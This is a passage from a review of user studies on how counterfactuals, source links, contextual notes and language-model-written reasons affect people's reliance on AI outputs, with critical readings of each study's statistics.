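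Participants rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on each factor to try to raise his salary. The group that read counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. But reading counterfactuals did not significantly change how well participants expected each factor to predict salary. It apparently made them more willing to treat the factors as causes without making them think the factors were better predictors. No group saw another type of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a list of important factors would have been less misleading.

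In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn found that the effect was weaker when they told participants that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes. A lender could add a similar sentence.

### Choosing what to show

A model with many inputs usually has many counterfactuals for the same person. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several different ones, because just one may concern something the person can't change. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with loan applications in which people understood the system better after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one.

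The mathematically closest counterfactual isn't always the one people prefer. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that it matched their preference in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then gave 41 people realistic credit scenarios over two days and used the results to build a two-stage model of how people choose, which predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. The samples are small, but a fixed distance would plausibly often fail, because earning another 4,000 may take one applicant a few extra shifts and be impossible for another.

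Designers can also give ranges instead of single values. An applicant told that an income of 38,000 would have led to approval may wonder about 37,500 or 45,000. The lender could instead say that the model approves any applicant with an income of 38,000 or more and at most one missed payment. For more complicated models, the upper end of a range can matter too, because a higher income may not always improve the output. One range in the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues ran from $412 to $1,013.

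That experiment had 252 participants, who imagined that a model had refused their loan applications. Three of the six versions of the screen gave a single value for each feature, and the other three gave ranges within which approval was certain. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to approval, what the model would decide about a new application, and which feature of an approved application could change the least before the model would refuse it.

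People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. They also felt they understood the system better. Understanding did not differ significantly between tables of numbers, sentences and number lines, although people answered faster with number lines than with sentences.

The gap is large, but the test favoured ranges, because a range gives the outcome for every application inside it and a single value gives it for only one. Many people who saw single values assumed that an application close to those values would probably succeed, which the model did not guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the extra information in a range. It had no output-only condition, so it can't show how much either display helped, and it did not test whether people could judge which applicants would repay.

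In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw the importance of each feature, a single-value counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. Only the group shown ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group shown the prediction alone.

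The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are superior. They also describe the smaller errors in estimating true prices as better understanding of the model, but those estimates test accuracy. No explanation significantly helped participants predict the model's output for new houses, which is a more direct test of understanding.

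The gain in accuracy may have come from greater reliance on the model. In the last part of the experiment, people who saw ranges let the model make the estimate more often than people who saw only the output. This was usually a good decision because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, because all the groups then relied on the model most of the time.

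### Why this confident?

A confidence score is also an output, so designers can search for what would change it. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) adapts the search to answer questions such as why a model is 70% confident and not 40% or less. The software looks for the smallest change to the input that moves the score past a chosen threshold without changing the prediction.

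In one example, the model predicted that a service worker earned less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. If the same person had been a manager, the prediction would have been the same but the score would have fallen to 30.1%. Le and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so 57.8% and 30.1% correspond to probabilities of about 79% and 65% that the prediction was right. Like the 31% in the fact-checking experiment, the lower score could mislead users into thinking that the prediction was probably wrong.

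Le and colleagues tested these counterfactuals in two studies of 90 people each, one on predicting income and the other on predicting which employees would leave a company. In each study, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw a table of counterfactual examples and 30 saw a graph of the score as one feature varied. All participants picked which of three people the model would be most confident about, gaining one point for a correct answer and losing two for a wrong one.

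Both displays significantly improved scores on this task and ratings of trust, compared with no explanation. The improvement in understanding is unsurprising, because the group without explanations had no information about how the features affected confidence. The studies did not measure whether people made more accurate decisions or relied on the right predictions.

The participants' comments show that several misread the table by picking the person who most resembled an example and ignoring the trend. In one case, the model's confidence that an employee would leave rose as daily pay fell, so the right choice from rates of 200, 201 and 247 was 200. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate at which they had seen the model most confident. People who saw the graph made fewer mistakes of this kind, but were often unwilling to extend a trend beyond the values shown.

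### Effects on users' decisions

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments showing that understanding a model does not always go together with making good decisions. Participants studied the decisions of an app that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. Some read counterfactuals, such as that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations with the same content, such as that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Other groups saw an app that judged whether chemicals were safe, a subject they knew less about.

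In the first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better after reading them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the cases, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

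Celar and Byrne theorize that a counterfactual makes people think of two possibilities, what happened and what might have happened, whereas a causal explanation initially brings only one to mind. This could explain the better decisions, but it doesn't explain why the predictions were no better. Everyone read one type of explanation or the other, so the experiments can't show whether either is better than showing the app's decision alone.

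The advantage may depend on the app being correct. In the last two experiments, the app's decisions and explanations were wrong. Participants found the explanations less helpful and made fewer accurate judgements about alcohol than about chemicals, the reverse of the pattern with a correct app.

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactuals help users catch a model's mistakes. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and assessed the movement's quality. They gave a first answer, saw the model's output with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three most important features. In the other, it also included counterfactuals, such as how much less the shoulder and elbow would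 have had to move for the model to give a lower score.

Each participant judged eight cases in each condition, three where the model was right and five where it was wrong. Lee and Chew report the changes as shares of all decisions, but the table gives them as shares of the right and wrong outputs separately.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Agreement with right outputs | Agreement with wrong outputs |
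|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) |
| Laypeople | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Everyone | 10 fewer of 51 (−20 points) | 39 fewer of 85 (−46 points) |

Overreliance fell and underreliance rose, for a net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136, or 21 percentage points. A gain this large depends on the model being wrong most of the time. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate model, the counterfactuals would improve their decisions only when the model was right in fewer than about 70% of cases. With a model that was right 80% of the time, participants' accuracy would fall by about 6.5 percentage points. For the therapists alone, the threshold is about 52%.

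The first answers also cast doubt on the size of the effect. On cases with wrong outputs, laypeople's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) fell by 18 points between their first and final answers with the chart alone, and by 14 points with counterfactuals. This four-point difference is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer agreements out of 50. Laypeople's first answers, given before they saw the outputs, may already have differed from more of the wrong outputs in the counterfactual condition, perhaps because the cases were easier.

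The study had only 17 participants, so it can only suggest what might happen in a clinic. Lee and Chew acknowledge this limit. It is also uncertain whether the counterfactuals themselves caused the effect. Participants averaged 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 seconds without, and some found the text confusing, so any extra paragraph that slowed them down might have had the same effect. They also trusted the system much less with counterfactuals, rating their trust at 45 out of 100 compared with 74 without. Lee and Chew note that 45 is closer to the model's 37.5% accuracy on these cases, but confusing text could lower trust in an accurate model too.

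Counterfactuals don't always make people more sceptical. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared them with rules and feature importance, and people who saw counterfactuals agreed with the AI most. In one of the study's two accuracy groups, they also had the lowest task performance, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. But their average score rose from 1.70 before the explanation to 1.85 after it, so the explanation did not obviously worsen their performance.

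### Forecasts of what each action would bring

For a loan officer, the relevant counterfactual is often what would happen if the officer decided differently. Some systems forecast the outcome of each available action and recommend the action with the best forecast. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* treats these forecasts as explanations of why the system recommends one action over another. The forecasts are faithful in a limited sense, because the system chooses by comparing them, but they don't show why the forecast for a particular loan is high or low.

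In the paper's pilot study, 121 people, who did not need expertise in lending, decided whether to fund 12 loans. All saw the system's recommendation, which was right for eight loans and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the predicted financial outcomes of lending and not lending, and a third also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

| Shown with the recommendation | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Decisions correct |
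|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| Feature importance | about 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Accuracy hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.70). Agreement rose by about 4 percentage points for right recommendations and about 9 for wrong ones. Because the system was right two thirds of the time, right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the two effects on accuracy almost cancelled out.

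As in the therapist study, the mix of cases affects the conclusion. The lending system was right 85% of the time in the researchers' own evaluation, and at that rate the same reactions would raise accuracy by about 2 points.

Most of the extra reliance came from forecasts of a loss. When the system predicted that a loan would lose money, people followed its recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% when they saw no forecast (p = 0.08). Forecasts of a gain made little difference. The researchers had expected this pattern because people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. But the system derives its recommendation from the forecast, so a predicted loss is not independent evidence that the recommendation is right.

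These forecasts are also hard to check for accuracy. A lender can see what an approved loan earned but never learns what a refused one would have earned. A forecast for an action that lenders rarely take could therefore be badly wrong for years without lenders noticing it in their own records. The study also had to use an estimate of each option's reward to define the correct decision.

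## Contextual notes, sources and facts about the model

A faulty model is likely to produce faulty forecasts, so a user who doubts an output needs something to check it against. A *contextual note* is a fact that designers add so that the user can assess the output. These notes fall into three groups, depending on whether they describe the case, the evidence or the system.

| Subject | Example | What the user can do with it |
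|---|---|---|
| Background | "Alicia Vikander is Swedish" | Notice that the answer doesn't fit the question |
| Evidence | A link to population figures, or a passage from them | Compare the answer with a source outside the model |
| The system | "Few training images showed dark skin" | Pick out the outputs that need more checking |

Outside facts can help even an ideal decision-maker, as the note about the faulty scanner did. Ordinary users also have to read the note, believe it and connect it with the output.

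### Missing background

Suppose someone asks a question-answering system which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system finds a paragraph about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander". The paragraph confirms that Vikander was in the film but doesn't mention that she is Swedish, so readers who don't already know this can't tell that the answer is wrong.

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, ran an experiment using questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. All 95 participants saw a small language model's answers, each with the paragraph it came from. One group saw only this, and a second also saw the other paragraph, which supplied the missing background. Each person judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong, which is close to the model's usual accuracy of about 76%.

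With the background, people agreed with 47% of the wrong answers instead of 61%, and they still agreed with 88% of the right ones. The fall in agreement with wrong answers had a p-value of 0.01, right at the threshold the researchers had set to allow for their many comparisons. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which was not a significant change. Because three in ten answers were wrong, a 14-point fall in agreement with them adds only about four points to accuracy.

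People's confidence in their mistaken judgements also rose, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. Goyal and colleagues warn of overconfidence and call this rise significant in their introduction, but at p = 0.03 it misses their own threshold. Confidence in correct judgements rose more, from 4.05 to 4.49, so people's confidence became a slightly better guide to whether they were right. (The reported p-value for this second rise, 0.08, is hard to reconcile with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.04.)

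Software that searches for background will sometimes find the wrong paragraph. To imitate this, the researchers gave a third group a mix of useful paragraphs and paragraphs that were on topic but did not help answer the question.

| Background shown | Right answers agreed with | Wrong answers agreed with | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 61% | 73% |
| Always useful | 88% | 47% | 77% |
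| Mixed group, useful paragraphs | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| Mixed group, irrelevant paragraphs | 74% | 60% | 65% |

Within the mixed group, people were significantly more accurate with useful paragraphs than with irrelevant ones. Irrelevant paragraphs also seem to have been worse than none, although this compares separate groups. They did not change overreliance, but they made people reject more correct answers. Perhaps people who expected a paragraph to confirm the answer thought the answer was wrong when it didn't.

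Even with useful background on the screen, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. They might have missed the important sentence, so a fourth group saw the necessary sentences highlighted in both paragraphs. This group still agreed with 46% of the wrong answers and was just as confident in its mistakes. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in a question, but still felt certain of the answer because the AI was usually right.

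### Sources beside a chatbot's answer

Chatbots often link to background information. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues tested these links and the supporting details that chatbots usually write. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each form.

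| Shown with the answer | Right answers agreed with | Wrong answers agreed with | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Supporting details | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one.

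Supporting details made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between those two effects was significant (p = 0.002), though the rise for right answers was not significant on its own.

Links alone produced the highest accuracy here because Theta was wrong half the time. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, people would be right in 69% of cases with links alone and 74% with links and details. Links alone would beat the combination only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. Adding links to supporting details is a safer choice, since people who saw both did better than people who saw only the details, whether Theta was right or wrong.

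Supporting details also exposed some of the errors, because three of the twelve paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its paragraph contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002).

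The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. People accepted about seven in ten of the answers that contradicted their own supporting details, which is discouraging because the paragraphs were short and required no special knowledge.

### Links that nobody opens

People opened a link in only 25.8% of the cases where Theta provided links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened links for all four questions that had them. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 63.8% of cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud may have changed their behaviour.

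When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. Across all answers, those who opened a link also took about twice as long (2.11 minutes versus 1.08). Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Even after opening pages that the researchers considered relevant and mostly accurate, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

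Unopened links also affected people's impressions. Participants rated how well Theta had justified each answer, and wrong answers averaged 4.87 out of 7 when people had links but didn't open them, compared with about 4.2 when there were no links. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources was enough to make an answer more credible. But participants did not accept wrong answers with unopened links more often than wrong answers without links.

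The result might be different with worse links. The researchers took their links from Perplexity AI, a search engine that uses language models. They cite older evaluations in which such tools often attached sources that did not support their statements and ChatGPT invented sources. A person who opens a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake will probably become more confident in the wrong answer. To someone who doesn't open the page, a bad link looks much like a good one. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

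### Evidence on the same screen

Designers can put the evidence next to the output so that users don't have to click through to another website. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where the two evidence documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three never opened either.

Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, the written explanation in 52%, the system's verdict in 41%, its certainty score in 31% and their own knowledge in 20%. Those who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less and the explanations more, though both relationships were weak.

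Position is probably not the only reason so many people read the documents. The researchers designed the task around evaluating a verdict, and the written explanations referred to the documents. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much they improved decisions. Participants accepted far fewer wrong answers than people in the Theta experiment did, but they could ask for more research without having to choose an answer themselves.

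Warren and colleagues left out the names of the documents' publishers so that participants' opinions of the publishers would not affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. Some apparently trusted a document more because it contained numbers, without knowing where the numbers came from.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the extracted fact, and a third read a language model's explanation of the evidence.

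| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decisions correct | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 91% | about 26% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | about 84% | about 19% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Written explanation | about 98% | about 60% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

(The two columns on acceptance follow from the overall rates of acceptance and accuracy that Irons and colleagues report, given that 70% of answers were right.)

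The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who read explanations accepted almost everything and were significantly worse at catching errors than either other group. They also had more trust in the model that had extracted the facts, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

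The instructions may have contributed to this overreliance. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway. People have good reason to accept an answer they believe has been independently checked, so a more even-handed explanation might have done less harm.

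The three paragraphs led to some underreliance. People who saw them accepted fewer answers than people who saw the full article, mainly when the answer was a list or a summary that a few paragraphs might not fully support. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject answers they could not confirm. This preference would also fit the effect of irrelevant background in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

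As with Theta, the best choice depends on the model's accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a better model, the group with explanations would decide correctly most often once the model was right more than about 82% of the time. That group would still miss 60% of the model's errors, a serious failing if the purpose of the task is to find them.

### Choosing what to show fact-checkers

An AI fact-checker can produce search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, so designers have to decide which to show. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested nine combinations. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's language model, Gemini, were accurate. An AI assistant had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict.

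The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But the assistant was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and people did better on those. The researchers therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people with these 280.

Only one of the nine combinations made people significantly more accurate than those who worked without help. It showed search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, and raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, that p-value is modest evidence of a real effect.

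When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that was not significant. Adding the reasoning and verdicts increased accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right but reduced it significantly when the assistant was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference in either case, which suggests that much of the benefit came from selecting the quotations.

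Quotations may do little harm because an assistant can show people the right page even when it misreads that page and gives the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues note that they can't tell how often this happened, because they sorted the cases only by whether the final verdict was correct.

The researchers then combined the assistant's verdicts on the easier sentences with majority votes by people on the 280 hard ones. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they had the quotations. Both were more accurate than the assistant's verdicts alone, so both show complementary performance.

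The two-point difference is less certain because the votes without help came from an earlier round, and people improved with practice. In a later round, voting without help reached 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. By then, the quotations no longer significantly improved people's accuracy, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores significantly reduced it. A display that helps beginners may therefore be of little use to them after a few weeks on the job.

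### More detail than people can use

A link or quotation usually leaves users to work out which parts of an answer it supports. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that divides a chatbot's answer, and the scientific papers behind it, into individual claims. Users can then see which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims the answer left out.

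The participants were 26 researchers at NASA. They edited two drafts about research on Mars missions, each about 300 words and written by a language model. While editing, they could ask a chatbot questions about four papers. For one draft, the chatbot's answers came with PaperTrail's claims, and for the other, with ordinary highlights that opened the source text.

People trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the highlights (4.22), but they kept about as much of the drafts. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the highlights, and the difference was not significant.

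Lower trust did not lead to more editing, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues call a gap between trust and behaviour. However, they measured editing by counting changed words, which doesn't show whether the sentences people left alone were true or false. The result therefore doesn't show that people relied on the drafts too much. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

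The participants' comments suggest that their doubts about the model did not lead to more editing partly because they lacked time to find out what was wrong with the drafts. They had about 20 minutes for each task, the software was slow, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. One wrote that time pressure had made them depend on the AI more and check it less. Participants also rated PaperTrail as significantly less usable than the highlights, and one found it cluttered on a small laptop screen.

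The notes may also contain mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the software PaperTrail uses to extract claims found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one set of texts and 62% of those that another language model had written for a second set. If the software misses a claim in a paper, PaperTrail could wrongly show a supported statement as unsupported.

### Facts about the model

Some notes about a model identify a specific weakness, while others warn only that it makes mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a skin-lesion tool is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 70% of patients with dark skin, and that 20% of patients have dark skin. The tool is then right for 90% of patients overall. Without further information, a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time in both groups would do best to follow every output.

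If she knows about the weak spot, she can diagnose the 20 patients with dark skin herself and be right in 92 cases. If she is only warned that the tool makes mistakes, she won't know which patients to concentrate on. If she responded by diagnosing 20 randomly chosen patients herself, she would be right in 88 cases, fewer than if she had ignored the warning.

The studies reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) broadly fit this reasoning. In the most encouraging one (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

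General warnings had weaker effects. In a randomized trial with medical students, Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how the students took diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's trust in AI generally, but it did not significantly reduce how much particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning.

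Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, along with two other measures, on 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but the measures generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some groups became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. That is fair if the goal is only to reduce overreliance, but a disclaimer can do this by making people reject more of the model's output, both correct and incorrect.

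A warning can make users less likely to agree with a model whether its output is right or wrong. In a task with two possible answers, if the model is right 90% of the time and the warning reduces both rates of agreement by 10 percentage points, users' accuracy falls by 8 points. Such a warning improves accuracy only when the model is wrong more often than it is right.

Users can't tell from a model's stated accuracy which outputs to doubt. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, stated accuracy also affected people's decisions much less than the accuracy they observed themselves.

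Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers give companies only limited legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compare tested a note about training data, and none varied the subject of the questions to see whether people check more carefully on subjects where AI is more likely to be wrong. It is therefore uncertain whether a doctor who reads "Trained on adults only" would treat the output differently for a ten-year-old patient.

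## Reasons written by language models

*Written reasons* are prose that a language model produces to support an output. Unlike a contextual note, which gives users a fact and leaves them to work out what follows from it, written reasons can give the whole argument. For example, a model might write that a mole has an uneven border and several colours, that both are signs of melanoma, and that the mole is therefore probably a melanoma. Written reasons take little effort to read, and they can be just as fluent when the output is wrong.

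### How the text arises

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it, so reasons written before the answer can influence it. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a user asks the model to work step by step, relies on this. Researchers introduced it to get better answers, and people only later started to treat the steps as explanations.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) described a student to GPT-4o, told it to say "pass" or "fail", and then asked for an explanation. Because the prediction came first, the explanation can't have influenced it, though it might still mention whatever drove the prediction.

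One model can also write the reasons for another model's output. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which an image classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, explained it. GPT-4V could describe which features of the photograph fitted a diagnosis such as melanoma, but not which parts of the photograph the classifier had used.

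A language model is better able to explain another model's output if it receives some measure of what that model relied on. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned SHAP values into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases and understood the model being explained much better, but the narratives did not change how often they agreed with its decisions.

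Explanations called chain-of-thought don't always put the reasoning before the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain step by step, and called the results chain-of-thought explanations. Their published example opens with the diagnosis, a cancer that has spread from the eye, and then lists the findings that support it, so the findings justify a diagnosis that GPT-4 had already written.

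### Plausible but not faithful

Reasons that come before the answer can be unfaithful too. Suppose a language model examines a photograph of a mole beside a ruler, writes about the mole's uneven border and concludes "melanoma". A researcher could test these reasons by removing the ruler from the photograph and leaving the mole unchanged. If the output switches to "benign", the ruler affected the original answer even though the model didn't mention it.

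Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that chain-of-thought explanations can misrepresent the factors that determine a model's predictions. They therefore ask only whether people can use a model's displayed reasoning to judge its answer, and don't treat that reasoning as a record of the model's computation.

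Lane, Boussioux and colleagues go further in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They argue that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale through the same process of generating probable text, so the rationale is a plausible story that fits the recommendation and gives no real insight into how the model reached it. This is a good reason not to assume that written reasons are faithful, but it doesn't show that they are always unfaithful, because probable text can happen to name the right cause. Checking whether it does requires a test like the one with the ruler.

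A language model can explain the same prediction in very different tones. To prepare their materials, Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive way. The tone of the explanations changed a great deal, but the prediction was the same under all three instructions for 56 of 58 people in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other. A user who took the forceful wording as a sign that GPT-4o was more certain would have been mistaken, because the researchers had asked for that wording.

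Unfaithful reasons can also be hard to fault as justifications. In one case from the dermatology trial, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match and that its colour and border were suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited criteria that were met only partly or ambiguously. A layperson could check each sentence against the photograph, agree with it, and accept the wrong diagnosis.

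A language model's written reasons help a user catch errors only if wrong outputs are harder to justify than right ones and the user can recognise a weak justification. If a model calls a mole suspicious because it is asymmetric, for example, a dermatologist may notice that the asymmetry is too slight to matter, but most patients would not.

### More persuasive text

Marusich and colleagues tested how people react to reasons written by a language model. Their 320 participants predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether people in the census data earned more than a threshold. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive reasons, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the decision was correct.

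Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive reasons would make people less accurate. The reasons did not improve accuracy either, but they made people follow the predictions more often. This increase was significant for neutral reasons and just short of significance for persuasive ones. It was smaller for extremely persuasive reasons, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language.

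In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions appeared to rise as much as agreement with right ones, and sometimes more. Equal rises would still increase accuracy, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If both rates had risen by 5 percentage points, accuracy would have gone up by 2 points (0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 5). With 80 people per display, a change of that size in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

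Persuasive wording had other possible drawbacks. About 31% of the people who saw the prediction alone or with neutral reasons were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, but the difference was not significant. People also took much longer to decide after extremely persuasive reasons, even though timing began only after the text had finished appearing.

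*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a related pattern when the judges were language models. Well-written narratives did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on four tasks, and on a fifth their accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. In one task, a comparison with empty text showed that the presence of text made the judges more confident, whatever its content. The diet-app experiment with empty explanations hinted at a similar effect in people, but language models are a poor substitute for people in a study of persuasion.

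### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

People in most of these experiments judged cases that did not matter to them. Lane and colleagues ran their experiment in a real competition at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 health equity proposals should advance to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The evaluators made some decisions without GPT-4, some with its recommendation alone, and some with its recommendation and written reasons.

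In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that evaluators did better with AI help than without it, whether or not the help included reasons. Adding reasons brought no further improvement. The paper's conclusions have changed between versions.

The newest version reports less favourable results for written reasons. According to its abstract, which the webinar series TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, recommendations without reasons improved decisions when the decisions were judged against an independent panel of experts. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's finding that recommendations with written reasons did not improve decisions, "despite inducing higher compliance".

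Written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow advice, especially advice to reject a proposal. Some of that advice was wrong, so evaluators turned down substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. They also let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the paper.

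Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time overall with either form of advice, compared with 54% when they didn't see the advice. If these second-hand figures are right, the reasons mostly changed *which* recommendations people followed, not how many.

Whether the change is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Later reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes the first round, but a good one that fails is out of the competition. A team looking for fraud might welcome more caution, even if it meant wrongly rejecting more good cases. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, since a "wrong" rejection here means one the panel disagreed with, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

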